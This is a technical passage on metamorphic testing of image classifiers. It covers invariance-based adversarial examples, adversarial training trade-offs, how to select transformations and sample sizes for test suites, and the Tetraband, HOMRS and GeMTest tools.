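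The last two rows come from two graduate students who checked whether each altered image showed what it was supposed to show. Most of the false alarms in the object-removing test arose because the photograph showed several objects and the dataset marked only one. For example, covering one sweet in a picture full of sweets leaves "confectionery" as the right answer. In other cases, the rectangle covered only part of the object.

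A confirmed violation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the students checked whether the object was gone or still there, but not why the prediction had changed. When only the object is left, a classifier may fail because it was never trained on photographs with a flat black background, even if it doesn't normally depend on the background. Tian and colleagues repeated the test on one network with 15 colours and got similar results, but all 15 were flat colours, so the unfamiliar flat background could still explain the failures.

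The students also knew the label and could compare the altered image with the original. Violations were more common when the object filled a small part of the image, and a tiny ball on a black surface may be hard for anyone to identify without the pitch and the players. People who had never seen the originals might have rejected more of the images with very small objects.

Still, unrecognisable images can't explain most of the violations. Over half of the images that caused a violation did so for three or fewer of the 18 ImageNet classifiers, and less than 3% did so for all 18. If most classifiers can recognise the object on its own, the image must contain enough evidence to identify it.

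The object-removing test is lenient in another way, because a classifier passes even if its certainty of "mouse" only falls from 0.95 to 0.94 after the mouse is removed. The low violation rates in the first column therefore don't show that classifiers seldom use the background. NASNetLarge, the most accurate of the 18, had the fewest violations when only the object was left and the most when the object was covered. Perhaps it is better both at recognising objects and at guessing them from their surroundings. Such guesses help on ordinary photographs, where mice often lie beside keyboards, but fail when the surroundings are unusual.

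Tian and colleagues also ran the tests on both correct and incorrect predictions. When removing everything except the object changed an ImageNet classifier's answer, the original answer was correct in 41% to 49% of cases, depending on the classifier. When the answer stayed the same, the original was correct in 82% to 88% of cases. A changed answer is therefore a useful sign that a prediction is doubtful, even though the object-preserving test can't prove that the background was responsible.

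Digit classifiers can also rely on clues in the background. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) added a single bright pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that gave away the digit. A residual network made no errors on these images but misclassified 73.8% of test images without the extra pixel. In a second experiment, each digit had its own background texture during training and a random one in the test, and the error rate was 87.8%. Faint noise would hardly have affected the first network, because the bright pixel would have stayed bright. Removing the pixel exposes the fault, though a person would barely notice the change. The identification codes on old tobacco-company documents are a natural example of the same kind of clue.

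With photographs, a tester can also replace the background instead of painting over it. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including recent types such as vision-language models, on objects against backgrounds that were more or less related to them. Accuracy fell steadily as the background became less related. Comparing one background with another helps to answer the objection to flat colours. In vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of small patches, the study found signs that individual patches still carried evidence of the object but the network failed to combine it into the right answer.

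### Small changes that people notice and classifiers miss

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a classifier fail. The familiar kind looks the same to people and gets a different prediction. The opposite kind, an invariance-based adversarial example, exposes excessive invariance. It is an image x* made from a source image x such that

f(x*) = f(x), h(x*) ≠ h(x), and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

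The prediction f stays the same, the correct label h changes to another valid label, and the change to the image is no larger than a limit ε.

Jacobsen and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2018 paper and put no limit on the size of the change. They built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image of a digit into a long list of numbers but uses only ten of them to choose the label. They combined those ten numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same outputs as the first. The unused numbers evidently contained most of what people would use to name the digit. The researchers also got similar pictures for ImageNet and used a search to produce them for an ordinary network that can't run backwards.

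In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, an extended version of their 2019 paper, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) asked how small such a change can be. Their program takes an MNIST digit, such as an 8, and slightly rotates and shifts each training digit that has a different label to find the closest match, say a 3. One version then copies only some clusters of the pixels that differ, to keep the number of changed pixels low. Another limits how much any one pixel may change, to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

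Forty people labelled the results. Each saw 100 digits, half of them ordinary. The table shows how often at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a label different from the original.

| Limit on the change | Made by | New label |
|---|---|---|
| few pixels (26 on average when it worked) | program | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel | program | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | program | 37% |
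| 0.4 per pixel | hand | 88% |

On 98 of 100 ordinary digits, everyone gave the same answer, so careless labelling can't explain these results. (For the first row, the paper counts 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 with no agreement, which makes 107 out of 100.)

The researchers then tested several classifiers on three sets of images that people had relabelled. An ordinary network agreed with people on 80% of the images with few changed pixels, 33% of those where each pixel could change by up to 0.3, and 51% of those where the limit was 0.4. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel agreed on 56%, 0% and 16%, respectively. Every classifier built for robustness agreed with people less often than the ordinary one on all three sets, although the sets were small, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

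An equality check would have given the opposite ranking. The robust networks kept their answers more often, so they would have had fewer violations.

### Why a large region of invariance causes mistakes

Tramèr and colleagues trace the fault to adversarial training, which developers use to make classifiers robust. A program searches the region around each training image, up to the limit ε, for the change that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to give the altered image the original label. This works as long as that label is correct for every image in the region. If the region around a 3 contains a 5, the network learns to label that 5 as a 3.

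A smaller region avoids this, but the classifier can still make other mistakes. Filling the gap in the white C, which turns it into an O, is a change of size 2.45, while moving the vertical stroke by one pixel is a change of size 6.3. No single limit on pixel distance handles both correctly. A classifier that ignores all changes up to 2 may still fail on the moved stroke, and one that ignores all changes up to 7 calls the O a C.

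Finding a distance measure good enough to solve the problem is no easier than building a perfect classifier. If a measure always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, a new image's nearest neighbour among labelled examples, one for each class, would always have the correct label.

The effect can occur without adversarial training. In the 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues consider a very simple classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and all others black. Noise with σ = 0.1 almost never moves a black or white pixel across that threshold, so the classifier does extremely well on noise tests. Adding strokes of brightness 0.4 to a white 1 can turn it into a 4. People can see the grey strokes, but the first step turns them black, so the rest of the classifier receives the same 1 as before.

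Some robust classifiers come with a mathematical proof. One network is guaranteed, for 87% of the test digits, to give the right answer and keep it under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images that the program had made with that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof would suggest. It agreed with people on 63% of those images (60% according to the paper's introduction) and on only 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same under changes large enough to alter people's answers.

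The size of the region is only part of the explanation, because a network trained to ignore changes within the region also seems to ignore some changes outside it. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with different limits, and agreement with people fell as the limit rose. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one, although changes that small seldom turn one clear digit into another. A network trained with a limit of 0.2 also did worse than the ordinary one on images changed by 0.3 or more.

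Such a network can still have high accuracy on the usual test set, because that set contains hardly any images between two classes. MNIST digits are centred and clean, so crude clues work well on them. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, although people write thin 8s and thick 3s. Light noise doesn't change this number much, so a network that relies on it can be accurate and robust to such noise without using the digit's shape.

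This doesn't mean that training on ordinary noisy scans is harmful. Adversarial training searches for the worst change in a region, which may well be the one that closes a gap. Random noise almost never closes a gap, so a network can learn to ignore the noise without learning to ignore the gap. Training on safe transformations may even help. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, though with large limits they still did worse than the ordinary network.

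### Beyond digits

The human study covers only MNIST, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because in 2020 it was the only image task on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large changes. They argue that photograph classifiers will show the same fault once they too are trained to withstand such changes. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by the same pixel distance as noise that nobody can see. The example shows that pixel distance is a poor guide for photographs too, but not how often a photograph classifier makes the mistake.

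A later paper, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), disputes how unavoidable the conflict is. It reports that a network trained on both kinds of adversarial example was relatively robust to both, provided that training used the two kinds together and not one after the other. This is consistent with the argument about regions, because once the training set contains a 5 made from a 3 and labelled 5, the network is no longer learning to give the whole region one label. The result suggests that the fault comes from what developers train the network to do, and that they can train it to do something better.

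The drawback is that the new labels can be wrong. The 2023 paper found that the earlier program didn't label its images correctly, and used labels from people instead. The human study supports this finding, since between 45% and 79% of the program's images did not get an agreed new label. A tester who assumed that all of the program's images had changed class would report many mistakes that the classifier hadn't made.

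Sometimes the tester can compute the new correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) do this for vision-language models that read charts in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*. They edit the data behind a chart so that the correct answer must change by a known amount. Suppose a model reads every bar at half its height. It reads a bar of 40 as 20 both before and after light noise, so it passes the noise test. If the tester raises the bar to 60, the model's answer should rise by 20 but rises by only 10.

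A model that reads every bar 5 units too high would pass that second test, going from 45 to 65. Doubling the bar from 40 to 80 exposes the error, because the answer should double to 90 but is only 85. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that two matched edits are enough to catch every error of the form av + b, where v is the true value. Models that mix up a chart's labels are harder to catch. No set of edits that only swap labels finds every mix-up, though moving all the labels round in a cycle catches most of those that swaps miss. In tests on three models, the checks ranked as the theory predicted, and a second method based on unchanged answers missed the same kind of error.

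## Selecting transformations for a test suite

A tester choosing among noise, rotations, stroke edits and latent-space steps can judge each candidate by asking five questions in order. In the table, "Explore" means the test has no pass or fail result.

| Question | Answer | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Would a competent labeller keep the label, for every class and strength? | yes | assert equal predictions |
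| | only for some classes, sizes or strengths | restrict the domain, then assert equality |
| | no, but the new label is known | require the new label |
| | nobody can tell beforehand | relabel the follow-up images, or only explore |
| Does the change occur in use? | yes | keep it |
| | no | only explore, unless it is an exact relation for finding programming errors |
| Which fault would a violation indicate? | one the tester can name | keep it and write the fault down |
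| | any of several | add a second test that separates them |
| | none | only explore |
| Does the test add anything to those already chosen? | it exposes mistakes on other source images | keep it |
| | it fails on the same images | drop it, unless it costs almost nothing |
| What would relabelling cost? | an affordable amount | relabel, including some pairs that passed |
| | too much | only explore |

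The tester should first check that a transformation preserves the label, because a violation is hard to interpret if the label may have changed. An average over all classes can hide a high failure rate in one class. For example, if 1% of altered digits lose their label, all of them 3s, and a tenth of the digits are 3s, then the change spoils one 3 in ten. The tester should therefore have people label images from every class, altered at the strongest setting, without showing them the originals. If only narrow 3s fail, the tester can exclude them and report how many were excluded, because the result won't cover them.

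The tester has to look at real inputs to find out whether a change occurs in use. For example, random specks imitate dust on the paper, but dirt on the glass of a sheet-fed scanner usually causes a line down the page. An office with such a scanner also needs a test with lines.

Naming the fault a test is meant to find can reveal that the test mixes two faults. If a classifier fails on slightly rotated digits, the cause may be the angle or the blur from interpolation, so the tester can run the same digits with only the blur. *Automatically Generating Metamorphic Relations via Genetic Programming* (2023) defines a good relation as one that exposes faults and raises no false alarms. The program it describes found such relations for 18 of 23 Java methods. For images, people still have to check for false alarms.

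The number of violations a test finds is a poor guide to what it adds to a suite. Suppose blur exposes mistakes on 25 of 1,000 digits, grain on 20 and dust on 10. If 18 of the 20 digits that fail under grain also fail under blur, grain adds only two. If only one of the 10 that fail under dust also fails under blur, dust adds nine and is the better second test. The tester shouldn't require a change to cause errors, although MNIST-C did, because a test that this year's classifier passes may reveal a fault in next year's.

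Relabelling takes little time for output-preserving noise because people only need to check the violations. If 2% of 5,000 pairs are violations and five people spend three seconds on each follow-up image, the work takes 25 minutes in total. For a near-neighbour change, the pairs that pass may also contain mistakes, and labelling all 5,000 follow-up images would take almost 21 hours.

### How many pairs are enough

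Let v be the true violation rate. The chance of seeing no violations in n independent pairs is (1 − v)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of v at which this chance falls to 5%:

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 300 pairs the bound is 0.99%, so the true violation rate could still be about 1% even if the test finds no violations. A tester who allows a few violations needs more pairs to reach the same bound.

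| Violations found | Pairs needed for an upper bound of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The bound applies only to images like those in the sample, altered in the same way. It also requires independent pairs, and several follow-up images made from one source image are not independent. A cramped 3 that fails under one pattern of grain will probably fail under others, while a large, clear 3 may pass every time. If n source images have m follow-up images each, and ρ is the correlation between the results for the same source, the pairs carry about as much information as

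nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 300 digits with ten versions each and ρ = 0.5, that is 545 and not 3,000. When the tester finds no violations, the results can't show what ρ is, so it's safest to count 300.

The tester can count a source image as failed if any of its ten versions causes a violation. If none of the 300 source images fails, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of such digits would fail at least once in ten tries. The same limit applies to the average violation rate per pair, because that rate cannot be higher than the share of source images with at least one violation. The extra versions make the test stricter, although they don't make the sample larger.

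Digits by the same writer are related too. If the tester takes all 14 digits from each of 20 forms, the sample has 280 images but only 20 people's handwriting.

### Digits on payment forms

Suppose a bank scans forms on which customers write an eight-digit account number and a six-digit amount, one digit to a box. A program cuts out each box and gives the classifier an image 40 pixels high, with strokes about four pixels wide. The tester looks at a few hundred scans and finds grain, slight blur and paper dust, as well as some 3s with almost closed gaps and some 7s with very short bars. All five changes occur in use. The tester leaves out JPEG compression because this bank stores its scans without loss.

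The limits below are illustrative, and a real bank would have to set its own by showing altered digits to its clerks.

| Change | Limit and domain | Fault | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | σ up to 0.1; ink and paper differ by at least 0.5 | fragility | equal predictions, with at most 1 exception in 5,000 pairs |
| Blur | σ up to 1 pixel; gaps at least 4 pixels wide | fragility | the same |
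| Dust | up to five one-pixel specks; gaps at least 3 pixels wide | fragility | the same |
| Closing the gaps of a 3 | digits that clerks read as 3 before the change | boundary between 3 and 8 in the wrong place | clerks' label, with at most 4 mistakes in 200 images |
| Shortening the bar of a 7 | 7s without a stroke through the stem | boundary between 7 and 1 in the wrong place | correct answers throughout each of 50 series |

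For the three kinds of noise, clerks kept the label of every digit they saw within these limits, so the tester asserts that the classifier's output stays the same. An upper bound of 1% on the violation rate would be too lax, because with 14 digits on a form, that rate could affect up to 14% of forms. One violation in 5,000 pairs gives a bound just below 0.1%, or at most 1.4% of forms. The 5,000 digits come from 5,000 different forms, and collecting them takes little work because the source images need no labels. The figures apply to forms as noisy as the test images, and most real forms will be cleaner.

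The clerks still look at each violation. If they no longer read the original digit, the pair doesn't count as an exception. If this happens more than a few times, the limits are too loose, and the tester tightens them and reruns the test. Pencil digits and cramped digits fall outside the domain, so they need an ordinary accuracy test with labels.

For the 3s, nobody can tell beforehand which follow-up images have become 8s. The tester takes one 3 from each of 250 forms, closes its gaps by a random amount and asks five clerks to name the result. If at least four clerks agree, the classifier has to give their answer. If they split between 3 and 8, the tester accepts either. If 200 images get an agreed label and the classifier mislabels four of them, the upper bound on its error rate is just under 5%. This is looser than for noise because the tester made these images to be difficult.

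At least 50 of the 200 should have 8 as their agreed label. If only four did, a classifier that always output 3 would make four mistakes and pass.

For the 7s, the tester makes ten images from each source digit, shortening the bar until it is gone. The classifier must answer 7 when at least four of the five clerks read a 7, and 1 when at least four read a 1. Otherwise, either answer passes. A single mistake fails the series. The ten images share a source, so each series counts as one case, and 50 series without a failure give an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate. The domain excludes 7s with a stroke through the stem because they don't turn into a 1 when the bar disappears.

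At three seconds per answer, labelling takes about an hour for the 3s and two for the 7s. If the bank had time for only one hour of labelling, the tester could still run the 7s as an exploratory test and record the bar length at which the prediction changes.

### Letting a program choose the transformation

A tester with many candidate transformations and little time can use a program to find the ones that cause the most violations. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (Spieker and Gotlieb, 2019) presents Tetraband, a tool that learns which transformation is likely to cause a violation for a given image. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses one of several actions, receives a reward and learns which action gives the highest reward in each situation.

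Tetraband describes a source image with 512 numbers from a separate neural network. A bandit algorithm uses this description to choose one of seven transformations. For rotation and shear, a second bandit chooses the angle. Tetraband then runs the classifier on the altered image, gives the bandit a reward of 1 if the prediction changes and 0 otherwise, and updates the bandit's estimates. It picks at random in 10% of rounds, and also compares several policies, so that it keeps trying transformations that have rarely changed the prediction.

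The bandits that choose angles have a different reward, because the tester wants to know the smallest change that causes a violation. A violation at 5 degrees gives a reward of 10,000, one at 10 degrees gives 5,000, and each further step of 5 degrees halves the reward. Choosing 10 degrees therefore gives a higher average reward than choosing 5 only if it causes violations more than twice as often.

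Spieker and Gotlieb tested a network that classified 96.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They first applied every transformation to all 10,000 test images. The table shows how many the network then misclassified, with rotation and shear set to 30 degrees.

| Transformation | All classes | Airplanes | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| left-right flip | 3.1% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| blur | 10.5% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
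| conversion to grey | 12.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| shear | 30.7% | 11.2% | 40.2% |
| inverted colours | 36.3% | 16.5% | 38.3% |
| rotation | 40.4% | 25.5% | 60.4% |
| vertical flip | 51.1% | 14.9% | 92.4% |

Spieker and Gotlieb also use these figures as violation rates. That is close enough, because the network misclassified only 3.4% of the unaltered images. The vertical flip must therefore have changed between 48% and 54% of its predictions.

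The vertical flip is the best of the seven tests by this measure, but its violations are weak evidence of how the network would do on ordinary photographs. People photograph horses the right way up, and the paper notes that upside-down objects are unlikely to occur in the dataset. The violations are still mostly real mistakes, because a person would call an upside-down horse a horse. The same test might be essential for a drone that tumbles in the air.

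With digits the flip would be worse, because an upside-down mirror image of a 4 or a 7 isn't a digit. Tetraband would learn to flip those digits, since it gets the same reward for a false alarm as for a real mistake. At the rates in the earlier false-alarm table, light noise that alters 0.1% of the labels yields a reward of about 0.02 per attempt, while a change that alters 30% of them yields about 0.28. Tetraband will choose the second far more often, even though it exposes fewer real mistakes. The tester therefore has to remove unsuitable transformations before Tetraband starts.

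In one pass through the test images, with one transformation per image, Tetraband lowered the network's accuracy to 54.0%, compared with 72.9% for random choices. Flipping every image vertically would have lowered it to 49% without any learning. Tetraband did worse than this partly because it explores part of the time. It did learn something about individual images, because for most transformations the violation rate was higher on the images it picked than on all images on average.

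Running every variant would mean 59 tests per image, or 590,000 follow-up images from 10,000 sources. Tetraband made only 10,000, taking 0.1 seconds for each, compared with 0.06 seconds for random choice. Running fewer tests matters most to a team that retests its classifier after every update. But because Tetraband picks transformations that are predicted to cause violations, its violation rate doesn't estimate the rate in use, and the 3/n rule doesn't apply to it.

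For more than 10% of the images, a rotation of at least 10 degrees changed the prediction. This result would be relevant to real use because a camera can easily tilt that far.

### Letting a program choose combinations

*HOMRS* (Tambon, Antoniol and Khomh, 2021) describes a tool that looks for a small set of combined transformations to use on any image from the same source. It starts with six basic transformations: rotation by up to 10 degrees, shifts of up to two pixels, shear, scaling, blur and contrast. It applies up to three of these in a row to form a chain, and a set contains up to five chains.

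HOMRS searches with a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II. The algorithm starts with 50 sets, scores them, exchanges chains between good sets and makes random changes, such as a new angle or the removal of a transformation. It scores each set on three goals:

- the share of the network's neurons that the altered images activate, which should be high
- the similarity between the patterns of active neurons that different chains produce, which should be low
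- the kill ratio, the share of source images for which at least one chain changes the prediction, which should be high.

Usually no single set is best on all three goals, so the algorithm keeps every set that no other set beats on all the goals together. It repeats the search five times on samples of a tenth of the images plus some on which the classifier was especially uncertain. The tester then picks one of the remaining sets.

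The table compares the average kill ratio of ten sets found this way with that of 30 random sets.

| | HOMRS | Random sets |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 76.35% | 20.55% |
| SVHN house numbers | 43.46% | 18.47% |

The sets worked about as well on images that the search had not used, with kill ratios of 78.25% and 41.25%. However, the search optimized partly for kill ratio and tried many candidates, so we should expect it to beat an average random set. Comparing it with the best of an equal number of random sets would be fairer. The share of active neurons hardly differed, at 82.87% and 80.87% for MNIST, so it did little to distinguish good sets from poor ones.

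To keep out unsuitable chains, HOMRS checks how certain the classifier is about the altered images. It runs each image several times with some neurons switched off at random and averages the answers. For every level of certainty t from 0 to 1, it counts how many altered images exceed t and requires at least

½((1 − t³)u + (1 + t³)l),

where u is the count for ordinary images and l the count for images of meaningless noise. At t = 0 the requirement lies halfway between the two counts, and at t = 1 it equals the count for noise.

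Three of the random MNIST sets contained a chain that failed this check. These three also had the highest kill ratios of all the random sets, so a tester who picked by kill ratio alone would have chosen them. As with the vertical flip, a high violation rate can be a reason to distrust a transformation.

Like the autoencoder-based validators, this check doesn't compare labels, so a chain that turned 3s into clear 8s could pass. It also relies on the classifier under test, which might be uncertain about readable digits of an unfamiliar kind, so HOMRS could reject a useful test. Tambon and colleagues leave users to ensure that the basic transformations are suitable. But distortions that are safe alone can be unsafe together, so people should also label a sample of each chain's results.

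HOMRS counts a source image only once, however many chains change its prediction. On the 10,000 MNIST test digits, an average set of five chains caused 15,926 violations, from 7,825 digits. The violations made up 32% of the follow-up images. If the chains failed independently, at least 85% of the digits would have had a violation, but only 78% did. The same digits tended to fail repeatedly, as one would expect when follow-up images share a source.

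### Standards and software

In November 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published *Artificial intelligence*, a 34-page overview of testing AI systems. It takes a risk-based approach, in which testers identify what could go wrong with a system and pick test techniques to match. This resembles asking which fault a violation would indicate, but here testers are choosing between techniques, such as metamorphic or random testing. The overview's table of contents has no heading on choosing metamorphic relations.

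The overview builds on a series of general software-testing standards. The volume on techniques, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2021), has a clause of about a page on metamorphic testing. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), an older report on AI-based systems, has a clause of similar length and calls the oracle problem the main challenge in testing such systems. A page is enough to introduce the method, but it leaves little room for advice on details such as how much an image of a 3 can be blurred before it is no longer recognisable as a 3.

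Software can automate most of the routine work. *GeMTest* (Speth and Pretschner, 2025) presents a free framework for writing metamorphic tests in Python and uses it to implement 218 relations in 16 fields, including image classification. The tester supplies the source images and writes three short functions: one alters an image, one runs the classifier, and one compares the two outputs. GeMTest then creates the test cases, runs all of them or a sample, and reports the failure rate for each relation. It can also display the images from a single test, which helps when someone has to relabel a violation.

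The tester still has to choose the transformation, its strength and its domain. GeMTest lets the tester add a function that checks whether an input is valid. This function can enforce a minimum gap width, but the tester has to know what width to require. The ready-made comparisons in GeMTest's *Advanced Usage and Detailed Guide* return only true or false, which suits checking that the output stays the same under noise. For a 3 with half-closed gaps, the tester has to collect the clerks' labels separately and write a comparison that uses them.

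GeMTest also counts test cases, not source images, so 3,000 passes may come from only 300 digit images. Speth and Pretschner plan to have the framework combine relations automatically, and testers would then have to set a limit for each combination too.
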